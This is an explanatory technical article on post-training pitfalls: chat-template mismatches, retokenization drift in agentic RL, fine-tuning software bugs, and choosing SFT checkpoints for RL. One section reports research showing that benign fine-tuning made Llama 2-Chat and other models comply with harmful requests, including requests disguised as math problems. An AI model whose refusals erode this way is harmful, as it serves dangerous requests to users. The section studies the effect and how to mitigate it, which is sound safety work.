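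A template's default options can also cause failures. Qwen3.5's templates turn reasoning on by default for models with 4 billion parameters or more and off for those with 2 billion or fewer. A developer who debugs a run on a small model and then moves to a larger one can get a different prompt from the same code. *Lesson*, an unsigned engineering note, describes a GRPO run in which a Qwen3.5 model reasoned up to the 2,048-token limit in every rollout without giving an answer. The program was set to ignore unfinished rollouts, so it ignored all of them and the gradient was exactly zero. This is a single account, but the result follows from the settings it lists. The job raised no error, although a reward and a gradient stuck at zero are easy to spot. *Lesson* recommends checking in code that the prompt contains no open reasoning block.

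### Gains from RL that only repair a mismatch

A model can also learn to overcome a bad template during RL, which then looks like a gain in ability. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined this in models trained by RL directly from a base model, without SFT. Many such projects started from Qwen2.5 models. Liu and colleagues tested two math-focused versions on five mathematics benchmarks with four kinds of prompt. DeepSeek's R1 template describes a dialogue between a user and an assistant and asks for reasoning and answer in separate tags. Qwen's own math template uses chat markers and asks for step-by-step reasoning. The other two prompts were the bare question with no template and the traditional format, which shows four worked examples before the question.

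| Prompt format, before RL | 1.5B model, average accuracy | 7B model, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Bare question | 33.1% | 38.2% |

RL with the Qwen template raised the 7B model's accuracy from 26.5% to 51.4%, a gain of 24.9 points. But before RL the model scored 38.2% on bare questions, so 11.7 of those points, nearly half, only recovered accuracy lost by applying the template. The share is also about half for the 1.5B model, which reached 42.1%. Under the R1 template, RL raised the 1.5B model from 7.9% to roughly 40%, and more than three-quarters of that rise was accuracy the model already had without a template.

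This subtraction does not prove that half of the RL updates went to learning the format, since the trained model may solve different problems than the base model did. But Liu and colleagues found further evidence by repeating the RL runs on the 1.5B model with four sets of questions. With the Qwen template, the best result came from training on 8,000 grade-school problems, which were much easier than the test questions. With the poorly suited R1 template, the model ended up performing worse when trained on narrow question sets. Their explanation is that a model with a roughly suitable template only needs RL to reinforce reasoning it can already do, while a model with an unsuitable one has to relearn that reasoning, which requires broad data.

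They suspect that Qwen's developers had included questions joined directly to answers in pretraining, which would make the bare question the familiar format. To test this, they further pretrained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on joined questions and answers. It scored 0.14% before RL and 20.7% after. A version further pretrained only on ordinary mathematical text went from 6.0% to 14.8%. The results are consistent with their suspicion but don't confirm it, because the first model had also been trained on more mathematics.

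Templates can also help: the Llama and DeepSeek base models in the study answered more questions with the R1 template than without one. A score of 0.0% may not reflect mathematical skill, since a checking program that cannot find the answer in an unfamiliar format would also give 0.0%. The fairest baseline for an RL run is the model before RL, under its best prompt, and Liu and colleagues included this baseline in their comparison.

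### Template mismatches and safety

The faults so far mostly reduced performance. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the template can also determine whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests, and that a deliberate mismatch helps in this case. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse such requests, on grade-school math problems. Some runs used a plain chat template, and others added Meta's recommended safety prompt, which tells the model to be helpful but safe. They sent each model 400 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5, counting only a 5 as harmful. The figures for fine-tuned models are averages over three runs.

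| Template in fine-tuning | Template in testing | Math accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | Plain | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| Not fine-tuned | Safety prompt | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Plain | Plain | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Safety prompt | Plain | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| Plain | Safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Fine-tuning on harmless math problems made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and the effect was largest when fine-tuning and testing used the same template. The model gave more harmful answers when both included the safety prompt than when neither did. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without the safety prompt and adding it afterwards, which kept most of the improvement in math. One possible explanation is that the model learns to comply mainly in the format used for fine-tuning, so a safety prompt left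 out of fine-tuning keeps its old effect. The researchers say they don't yet understand the mechanism well.

Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern in Mistral 7B Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its size depended on the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on medical conversations, Llama 2-Chat gave harmful answers to less than 4% of the requests under every combination of templates. Adding 2,483 examples of safe responses to the math data brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero for requests similar in style to those examples. It worked less well on 100 harmful requests that they disguised as math problems. The model still complied with 12% of these when the safety prompt was used in both fine-tuning and testing, compared with 4% when it was used only in testing.

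These models all date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the consequence for testing doesn't depend on the exact numbers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned with the plain template, gave harmful answers to 4.5% of the 400 requests with the safety prompt and 22.8% without it. A developer who tested the model with the prompt and released it without would have underestimated the rate of harmful answers by a factor of about five.

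## Text that is turned back into different tokens during reinforcement learning

Even when every program applies the same chat template, the trainer can receive the correct text encoded as different tokens from those the policy sampled. The sampling engine generates token IDs, but many pipelines convert these to text, process the text and encode it again for the trainer. Several token sequences can represent the same text, so re-encoding doesn't always recover the original sequence.

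### Why decoding and encoding are not inverses

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by merging short pieces of text into longer ones and keeps the short pieces as tokens too. In an example from Dong and Qin's *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026), the Qwen2.5 vocabulary has tokens for "The", "T" and "he". The encoder applies its merges in a fixed order, so it always turns this word into the token "The". The decoder only joins the text of the tokens, so "T" followed by "he" also decodes to "The". Even a model trained only on the encoder's sequences gives some probability to other sequences that decode to the same text, and it occasionally samples one.

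Suppose the policy samples "T" and then "he", and the answer earns a high reward. The update should raise

log π(T | prompt) + log π(he | prompt, T)

but a trainer that received only the text raises log π(The | prompt). It reinforces a token that the policy never sampled, and it evaluates every later token after a different prefix. The reward doesn't change, because the text is the same.

Sometimes the fault can be detected from the number of tokens, because the engine's two log-probabilities no longer match the trainer's one token. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes training that eventually stops with an error about mismatched sizes. But the count can also stay the same, as when a model generates "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING" and the encoder returns "HAV" and "ING". This example comes from vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a 2025 post by the developers of the sampling engine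 vLLM and of Agent Lightning, a framework for training agents. Other developers have since adopted their term, retokenization drift.

### How agents make it worse

In each turn of an agent's work, the model writes a tool call, a program runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model. The program that manages this loop is called the harness; Claude Code and Codex are examples for programming tasks. Most harnesses exchange text messages with the model, not token IDs. In the most obvious training loop, the program keeps a list of messages, formats and encodes the whole list before each turn, and does this again at the end for the trainer. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a post on the training framework Miles, gives 30 to 50 turns as typical for a software-engineering task, so a response's tokens have many chances to change.

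Parsing can change the text as well as the tokens. The engine converts a tool call into a structured object, and the chat template later turns that object back into text. In an example from LMSYS, the model writes `{"cmd":"ls"}` and the template returns `{"cmd": "ls"}`. The extra space changes the token IDs but not the meaning. vLLM warns that some parsers also correct invalid JSON. The trainer then receives a valid call, so RL cannot discourage the model's mistake.

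Chat templates that remove earlier reasoning cause a larger change. The Qwen3 and Kimi K2 templates remove reasoning that comes before the latest user message. In an ordinary chat, this happens only when a person replies. But the Terminus-2 harness sends the output of terminal commands as user messages, so the template removes the reasoning behind each command once its output arrives. The trainer may then evaluate most of the agent's actions without the reasoning that led to them.

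### How far re-encoding moves an update

Dong and Qin measured the effect of changing tokens while leaving the text intact. From one checkpoint, they computed an update on a batch of eight rollouts as sampled. They then split some of the tokens into two shorter ones with the same text and computed the update again from the same checkpoint, with the same rewards and advantages. For scale, they computed a third update on a different batch. The distance between two updates is

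c = ‖ΔW₁ − ΔW₂‖ / ½(‖ΔW₁‖ + ‖ΔW₂‖)

where ΔW is the change in the trained weights. Their ratio R is the average c between the original and split versions of a batch, divided by the average c between the original batch and a different one. R is 0 if splitting has no effect and 1 if it moves the update as far as replacing the data would.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on three-digit addition with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Splitting one random token per rollout, about one token in 25, gave an R of 0.556. R is measured against the effect of replacing the batch, which is a demanding comparison because updates from different batches pointed about 72 degrees apart on average. This R corresponds to an angle of roughly 38 degrees.

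| Tokens split | R | Alignment across batches (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, at random | 0.475 | 0.026 |
| 10%, at random | 0.730 | 0.067 |
| 33%, at random | 0.945 | 0.145 |
| One per rollout, the earliest possible | 0.715 | 0.160 |
| One per rollout, at random | 0.556 | 0.037 |
| One per rollout, the latest possible | 0.433 | 0.026 |

Splitting the earliest possible token moved the update 1.65 times as far as splitting the latest. An early split changes the context for more of the rollout, but Dong and Qin found that this alone did not explain the differences. The first and last tokens of an answer also tend to be different words, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of position.

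R also rose with the share of split tokens in three larger models, of up to 8 billion parameters. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA reduced the average R from 0.764 to 0.511. One random split per rollout still gave an R of 0.426 when only the raw gradients were compared, without the optimizer.

The last column of the table addresses whether these errors would cancel out over many batches. If d_i is the difference between the two updates for batch i, then ρ is the average dot product of d_i and d_j over pairs of different batches, divided by the average squared length of d_i. Unrelated errors give a ρ of 0 and identical ones give 1. The differences caused by replacing the batch had a ρ of only about 0.01. The sum of N errors has a squared length of

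N · ‖d‖² · (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ‖d‖² is the average squared length of one error. With a ρ of 0.160, the shared direction contributes more to this sum than the individual errors do once N exceeds about seven. The alignment was weaker at later checkpoints but did not disappear. However, Dong and Qin compared batches only within each checkpoint, so the direction may change as training proceeds, which would limit the buildup.

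They also prove that, in a simplified model, no reweighting of the update can undo the effect. Suppose the policy samples ab from the strings aa, ab, ba and bb. If each string is a single token, the model has one table of four probabilities. A gradient step of strength λ lowers the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of each unsampled string in proportion to that string's probability, so log(π(ba)/π(bb)) changes by λ(π(bb) − π(ba)). If each letter is a token, the model has one table for the first letter, another for the letter after a, and a third for the letter after b. Sampling ab doesn't change the third table, so the ratio of ba to bb stays the same. Unless ba and bb are equally likely, the two updates can match only if both are zero.

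The proof doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because they share weights between tokens instead of using separate tables. But Dong and Qin still found a substantial gap between the updates with all five training objectives they tried on a real model, including one with GRPO's clipped ratios.

### How often it happens, and what it costs

To find out how often re-encoding changes tokens, Dong and Qin sampled 2,048 rollouts in each of 12 settings, decoded them and encoded the text again. Changes were most common for Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, affecting 5.2% of rollouts with a chat template in the prompt and 4.1% without one. In the other ten settings, at most 0.39% of rollouts changed. An affected rollout had only 2.6 changed tokens on average, so changed tokens made up at most 0.08% of all tokens in any setting.

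The lowest rate in the splitting experiments, 3%, is almost 40 times higher. The experiments also split tokens, whereas re-encoding mostly merged them. Of the 274 places where re-encoding changed the tokens, it merged tokens in 201, moved a boundary in 65 and split tokens in 8. Dong and Qin could not test merging at comparable rates because their rollouts had too few places where tokens could be merged.

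To test whether splitting tokens affects accuracy, they then trained 18 pairs of models on GSM8K. In each pair, one model trained on the sampled tokens and the other on the same rollouts with a tenth of the tokens split. The model trained on the sampled tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs, which is unlikely by chance (p = 0.031). Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the average effect could be zero. Their preregistered analysis plan excluded pairs in which the model trained on sampled tokens scored below 10%. This removed two pairs and gave a lead of 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. But excluding pairs where that model did badly biases the result in its favor, so they gave priority to the figure for all 18 pairs. The runs were also noisy, and the gap in final accuracy between two runs that differed only in the order of the data had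 a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

Splitting a tenth of the tokens, more than 100 times the highest rate in the audit, did not produce a clear average loss. For short tasks with a single response, re-encoding unchanged text probably reduces accuracy very little. The experiments are less informative about agents, where parsing and templates also change the text. Dong and Qin constructed some cases of this kind. Reapplying a template preserved the text in only two of six cases, and rewriting a tool call preserved it in none of nine. They did not measure how such changes affect an update.

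### An agent that stopped collapsing

Zong, Chen and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a much worse case in *AT2PO*. They tried to reproduce Tree-GRPO, a method that arranges an agent's rollouts in branching trees. With Qwen3 models, training with the published code was unstable and often collapsed early. The code decoded each response, parsed it for tool calls, added the tool's output to the conversation as text, and re-encoded everything for the trainer. The researchers changed the pipeline to keep the sampled token IDs and compared the two versions on Qwen3-4B, using questions that take several searches to answer. With the IDs preserved, gradient size and the policy's entropy (a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens) stayed steady, and training did not collapse.

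Zong and colleagues blame differences in tokenization between identical strings, but they do not count the changed tokens, and other evidence suggests a broader cause. Dong and Qin's audit found that simple re-encoding changed very few rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Tree-GRPO also completed training on Qwen2.5-7B, although it scored lower than ordinary GRPO. Parsing may have altered the text of Qwen3's responses, or the encoder may have merged characters where a response met a tool's output. Dong and Qin found such merges at only 19 of 8,564 boundaries in math solutions, but that rate may not hold for search results, which are a different kind of text.

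The two experiments also differ in how errors can grow. In normal RL, a bad update changes the policy that generates the next rollouts, so one error can lead to more. Dong and Qin sampled their rollouts once and trained on that fixed set, which made the comparison cleaner but removed this feedback. The AT2PO comparison is good evidence that keeping the token IDs repaired that pipeline, but it doesn't show that harmless-looking splits such as "T" and "he" caused the collapse.

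*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks that could take 300 or more tool calls. Preserving the sampled tokens and fixing numerical differences between the sampling engine and the trainer together reduced the gap between their log-probabilities from 0.021 to 0.013, but these figures do not separate the effects of the two changes.

### Keeping the sampled tokens

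The usual remedy is a design called token-in, token-out, in which no program re-encodes text that came from the model. It works as follows:

1. A server between the harness and the sampling engine encodes the opening messages and sends the token IDs to the engine.
2. The engine returns the sampled IDs with their log-probabilities, and the server saves both in a buffer for that rollout.
3. The server decodes a copy of the response for the harness, which uses it to run the tool. This copy never goes back through the encoder.
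4. When the tool's result arrives, the server encodes only the new message and appends its IDs to the buffer. The engine continues from there.
5. As in SFT, a mask restricts the loss, here to the sampled tokens. The trainer uses the rest of the buffer only as context.

If training reuses the token IDs that the model sampled, "T" and "he" remain two tokens throughout. Developers could not easily do this with the standard text interfaces, which returned only strings. vLLM added an option to return token IDs in version 0.10.2.

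The fourth step is the hardest because the new message needs the template's markers around it. Hugging Face formats a dummy conversation with and without the tool's result and keeps the difference. This works only if adding the result leaves the earlier text unchanged, which was true for 18 of the 19 model families Hugging Face checked. The exception was Qwen3's original template, because its reasoning block disappears.

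The boundary between old and new tokens can also need repair. Qwen3 stops generating at its end-of-turn marker, but its template puts a line break after that marker, so Miles adds it. GLM-4.7 ends a turn by generating the marker that opens the next message, and it may generate the user-message marker when a tool result comes next. Miles replaces the wrong marker and masks that position from the loss.

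Developers could avoid joining turns by saving the token IDs and training on each model call separately, as earlier versions of Agent Lightning did. This is correct, but the trainer has to process the same long history again for every call. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a framework for training agents inside existing harnesses. Over three training steps, joining calls where possible cut the number of updates from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 189.5 to 35.2 minutes.

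### When the harness edits the history

Keeping a single buffer is simple when the training program runs the agent itself. But an outside harness typically sends the whole message history with every call, and it may have changed that history by summarizing old turns or dropping reasoning. It may also start subagents with their own histories. Current frameworks handle this differently. The table includes the designs described in *Miles v0.1* (RadixArk, 2026) and *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

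| Framework | What the model receives | When two calls share a training sequence | What happens after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | Saved tokens plus newly encoded messages | The harness's messages match the saved ones | Depending on the mode, the server rejects the request or starts a new branch |
| Agent Lightning v1.0 | The full history, encoded again | The new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as the last prompt and response | A new sequence begins |
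| Polar | The full history, encoded again | The new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as the last prompt | A new sequence begins if the edit changes that earlier prompt |

In Miles, whether the server reuses tokens depends on how strictly it matches messages. Under the strictest setting, a tool call that comes back with different spacing counts as an edit, so the server discards tokens it could have reused. A looser setting ignores such formatting. The loosest setting compares only each message's role and visible text. Tool-calling messages often have no visible text, so two different calls can count as the same message, and the trainer then keeps a call that the agent never made. *Miles v0.1* warns that this mismatch is silent.

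Agent Lightning keeps the prompt as the model received it, but has to start a new training sequence whenever re-encoding changes even one token. In its coding runs, only 36% of rollouts remained one sequence, and the average rollout produced 2.4. Subagents and summaries account for some of these splits. Splitting can also distort the advantages. Suppose one rollout gets a reward of 1 and is split into three sequences, while another gets 0 and stays as one. The average reward is 1/2 over rollouts but 3/4 over sequences. He et al. recommend averaging over rollouts, so that token changes from re-encoding do not affect the baseline.

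Polar's check is looser. It requires the earlier prompt to be unchanged, but not the response after it. Polar builds the training sequence from the response's original tokens, so each sampled token appears in the training data exactly as the model produced it. However, the context may still be wrong. For example, if the model sampled "T" and "he" in its first turn and the next prompt contained "The", the model wrote its second response after "The", but the trainer evaluates that response after "T" and "he". He et al. criticize this kind of substitution in two other frameworks, AReaL and verl Uni-Agent, because it makes the data off-policy. They list Polar among the frameworks that do not do it, but the merging procedure that Xu et al. describe has the same effect. Miles avoids the problem because its server gives the saved tokens to the engine before the model responds.

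For edited histories, Hugging Face suggests the simpler rule of treating everything up to the last edit as a prompt and training only on what follows. The loss then applies only to tokens that the policy sampled in the same context used for training, but if a harness summarizes its history often, there may be only a few hundred tokens left to train on out of tens of thousands. Agent Lightning and Polar keep the earlier calls as separate sequences, so an edit late in a rollout doesn't remove them from training.

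## Faulty fine-tuned checkpoints, and model outputs reused as training data

RL can start from a badly trained checkpoint even when the template and tokens are correct. Errors from RL can also get into fine-tuning, because developers often fine-tune a new model on responses from an RL-trained one, as DeepSeek did for R1.

### Two bugs in fine-tuning software

During 2025, several research groups proposed mixing SFT and RL in a single stage. They reported better results in mathematics than the standard pipeline, which runs SFT first and then RL. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced this advantage to weak SFT models in the baselines, caused mainly by two bugs in widely used training software.

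The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models with limited memory. A batch of examples often doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, so the program splits it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each in turn, and adds the gradients together before the optimizer changes the weights. To save more GPU memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimizer in the computer's main memory and copy the gradients there. But it copied only the gradient from the first micro-batch. The other gradients were added up correctly on the GPU but never reached the optimizer. With a batch of 64 examples in eight micro-batches, the program would process all 64 but update the model from only the first eight.

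The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024. It affected any program that used this memory-saving option, including the popular training libraries TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory. Limozin and colleagues moved the copying step so that it runs after every micro-batch, and DeepSpeed's developers accepted the fix.

The other bug was in how programs averaged the loss. The SFT loss should be an average over all the response tokens in a batch. OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl, another training library, instead averaged within each micro-batch and then averaged the results. Suppose one micro-batch has 100 response tokens with a loss of 2.0 each, and another has 900 with a loss of 1.0 each. The correct average is

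(100 × 2.0 + 900 × 1.0) / 1,000 = 1.1

but the average of the two averages is 1.5. This also changes what the model learns. Each token in the small micro-batch gets a weight of 1/200 and each token in the large one gets 1/1,800, when all of them should get 1/1,000. A token from the small micro-batch therefore counts nine times as much as one from the large one. The same error occurs when several GPUs each average their own share of a batch.

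The code came from pretraining, where programs pack text into sequences of equal length and the two averages are the same. In SFT, the loss mask excludes prompts and the responses vary in length, so the averages differ at almost every step. The fix is to add up the losses and the token counts across all micro-batches and GPUs, then divide once. verl's developers made this change in November 2025, but OpenRLHF's and Llama-Factory's had not done so when Limozin and colleagues published their findings.

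To measure each bug's effect, Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 math problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They trained each version three times and averaged its scores on five math benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark.

| Fine-tuning program | Average score | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
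| Averaging fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl, an independent program | 53.8 | 0.1 |

Fixing the optimizer alone recovered 5.1 of the 5.7 points. The averaging fix added less than a point, which is close to the variation between runs, so its effect on the score is less certain, though the fix made the loss curve noticeably steadier.

Both failures were silent. The optimizer bug shifted the average loss and made the gradients look much smaller than they were, but an engineer would need a correct run for comparison to notice. *What Broke & Why* recommends a short SFT run before RL to test the whole pipeline, because faults in the data, tokenizer, mask or training loop will show up there. In its example of a healthy run, the loss falls smoothly from 1.286 to 0.307. That test catches many faults, but it took the comparison with verl to expose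 DeepSpeed's bug. A smoothly falling loss would not have revealed it, because a model still improves when it learns from a fraction of each batch.

### What the bugs did to RL and to published comparisons

RL did not make up for the damage, as runs from a correctly trained checkpoint began with a higher reward and ended with a higher score. On six math benchmarks, Limozin and colleagues' corrected SFT model averaged 52.2, and 500 steps of RL raised this to 57.0. The best published score for a mixed method was 53.2. A shortened pipeline with 50 RL steps reached 55.6 and used about 45% less computation than LUFFY, one of the mixed methods.

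The gap was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen less mathematics in pretraining. The corrected pipeline averaged 43.7, compared with 21.5 for the best mixed method. Earlier researchers had given this model a simplified chat template because they found it couldn't follow the full one. After correct fine-tuning, it followed the full template, so they may have mistaken a fault in training for a limit of the model.

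The five mixed methods had weak SFT baselines for different reasons:

| Method | Problem with the SFT baseline |
|---|---|
| LUFFY | Its developers used OpenRLHF, which had both bugs |
| ReLIFT | Its developers used Llama-Factory, which had both bugs, but have not published their exact settings |
| Prefix-RFT | Its developers took their baselines from LUFFY |
| SRFT | Its developers used a learning rate ten times lower than the others did |
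| HPT | Its developers did not describe their SFT setup in detail, so the bugs are only a presumption |

SRFT's case involved no bug. When Limozin and colleagues repeated its SFT stage with the published settings, the model averaged 48.3, compared with 53.8 under the settings that the LUFFY and ReLIFT groups used. Against the stronger baseline, SRFT's lead over SFT alone falls from 7.6 points to 2.1.

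The mixed methods ran in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer bug weakened only the models they were compared with. The corrected results overturn those comparisons, but they don't prove that mixing SFT and RL is useless. Limozin and colleagues tested two models on mathematics, and SRFT still had a higher average on non-mathematics benchmarks (62.5, against 59.9 for the corrected pipeline). A mixed stage might also help if it started from a well-trained SFT checkpoint, which none of the five groups reported trying.

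### Whether the best fine-tuned model is the best start for RL

Fixing the bugs improved the model both before and after RL. Several studies since 2025 have tested whether developers should always start RL from the highest-scoring SFT checkpoint, mostly by changing how long SFT lasts or which examples it uses.

SFT checkpoints are usually scored by pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models on math problems, using more than a million GPU hours. They compared pass@1 after SFT with pass@1 after RL by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.75 for Llama 3 and 0.78 for Mistral-NeMo when they varied the amount of data and the number of passes over it, and 0.69 and 0.70 when they varied the choice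 of examples. In one linear fit, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in the final result. The score is therefore useful for ruling out poor checkpoints but unreliable for choosing among good ones.

Their counterexamples mostly involve repetition or easy data. Mistral-NeMo's SFT score kept rising through four passes over the same examples, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. SFT greatly raised a Qwen3 model's score, but the more SFT the model had, the worse it did after RL. Training on the shortest solutions raised SFT scores faster than training on a random selection, but led to a lower final score.

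In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) found that RL largely reversed the ranking of one model's fine-tuned checkpoints but not another's. They fine-tuned each of two coding models for different lengths of time, then gave every checkpoint the same 400 steps of GRPO. They measured the outcome by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten answers is correct.

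| Passes over the SFT data | Qwen 3B: pass@1 before RL | Qwen 3B: best pass@10 during RL | DeepSeek 6.7B: pass@1 before RL | DeepSeek 6.7B: best pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 35.1% | 86.1% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 38.3% | 89.1% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 67.1% | Not run | Not run |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 41.3% | 88.1% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 41.3% | 88.8% |

For the Qwen model, the correlation between the two columns was −0.75, and the checkpoint with the best SFT score was the worst starting point for RL. For the DeepSeek model, Aphale and Liu report a correlation of +1.00, but this is between pass@10 before and after RL, and it covers only four checkpoints with nearly equal results.

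The size of Qwen's reversal also depends on the measurement. In a second evaluation after RL, with 128 samples per problem, the checkpoint with one pass of SFT scored 59.7% and the one with 5.8 passes scored 55.3%. By that measure, RL had made all five Qwen checkpoints worse.

### Why more fine-tuning can leave less to learn

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that a group of eight is all correct or all wrong is

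p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

The expected share of groups that carry no signal exceeds one half when p is below 8.3%. In one of Aphale and Liu's runs, p for the most heavily fine-tuned Qwen checkpoint had fallen to 2% by step 200, and at that rate about 85% of groups would carry no signal. At the DeepSeek model's starting rate of 35%, only about 3% would.

The formula explains why a model with a very low success rate stays there, but not why the rate fell in the first place, since that checkpoint had the highest success rate before RL. Aphale and Liu attribute the fall to low entropy, arguing that long SFT concentrates probability on so few continuations that the eight answers come out nearly identical. Entropy did fall, from 0.227 to 0.120, but they measured it only for the first token of each answer. Entropy also doesn't track the RL results closely. The checkpoint with 3.8 passes had higher entropy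 than those with 1.9 and 2.9 but did worse in RL. Neither adding a KL penalty nor softening the SFT targets fixed the collapsed checkpoint.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, found similar symptoms in a more extreme case. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes. The 32-pass model had a slightly higher average score than the 2-pass model before RL (10.0 against 9.1), but a lower one after it (14.9 against 17.0). The longer run also reduced entropy from 0.184 to 0.024. During RL, the overtrained model had larger gradients but its weights changed less, which the researchers describe as a loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning.

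They partly undid the overtraining by averaging the model's weights with those of the base model and then restoring the neurons most responsible for its overconfident predictions. This cut the score before RL to 5.4, the lowest in the comparison, but raised the score after RL to 17.5, the highest by half a point. Averaging alone accounted for most of the gain, reaching 17.0. Few developers would train for 32 passes, but a milder version of the problem appears in *SignalReasoner* (2026), which describes a 3-billion-parameter model for wireless communication problems. Its developers found that the last SFT checkpoint was a noticeably worse start for RL than an earlier one, so they used the earlier one.

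Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*. SFT trains a model on another model's solutions, while RL trains it on its own. A small model may learn to start a solution the way a larger one does and then be unable to continue it. They compared 19 models that differed mainly in the loss function used for SFT, and the rankings changed considerably after RL. For Qwen3-1.7B, a loss that trained only on tokens the model already gave a high probability produced the best score after SFT and the worst after RL.

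Their remedy, PEAR, gives less weight to a token if the model would be unlikely to write what follows it in the example. The weight of the token at position t is

G_t = γ^(T−t) · ∏_{j>t} π_θ(y_j | x, y_<j) / π_β(y_j | x, y_<j)

where T is the length of the example, π_θ is the model in training, π_β is the model that wrote the example, and γ is slightly below 1. The product is an importance ratio for the rest of the solution, and the program limits its size to keep training stable. After identical RL, PEAR raised average accuracy on math benchmarks from 39% to 43% for Qwen3-4B and from 35% to 41% for Qwen3-8B. It does not always raise the SFT score, so a developer who judged it by that score might reject it.

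### Better predictors, and where they fail

Kang and colleagues recommend pass@64 as a predictor. It gives credit for problems that a model solves only occasionally, which RL can turn into problems it solves reliably. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A problem that a model solves 4 times in 256 attempts has a pass@1 of 1.6% but a pass@64 of 69%. Across their experiments, the correlation between pass@64 and the final result was between 0.92 and 0.98.

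The loss on held-out examples did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.94. A rising held-out loss predicted a worse result from RL, even while the SFT score was still improving. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's SFT models far past the point where held-out loss starts rising and chose among them by reward-model score. These results suggest this is risky for reasoning models. Held-out loss is useful only for comparing checkpoints trained on the same kind of data, since a different dataset changes the loss for other reasons. Training loss is a poor guide to when to stop. *What Broke & Why* advises ending SFT when the loss flattens, but in Liu and colleagues' experiment the training loss fell from 0.111 at 2 passes to 0.002 at 32.

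Pass@k doesn't always predict RL results either. The Qwen checkpoints that Aphale and Liu tested all had a pass@64 between 89.7% and 93.2%, but their RL results were very different. Zhang and colleagues found that pass@k did not always rank checkpoints correctly when they changed the loss function. Pass@k worked well in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), which applied RL to checkpoints from different points in pretraining and found that those with a higher pass@k generally stayed ahead. Pass@k probably measures differences in knowledge better than it measures the overconfidence that comes from repeating SFT data.

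*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes a test that uses a short RL run instead. The run rewards answers that match the majority of the model's own answers, and the test measures how many steps pass before the accuracy of that reward falls below 1%. Among seven models, those that took more steps to reach that point also gained more from ordinary RL, and the test predicted those gains at least as well as pass@k. But these were separate models from three families, so the result may not apply to choosing among checkpoints of a single model.

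### How a rewarded habit spread through OpenAI's models

A checkpoint can also pass on habits, and these can return when model outputs are reused as training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, so staff checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

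The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt instructed the model to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

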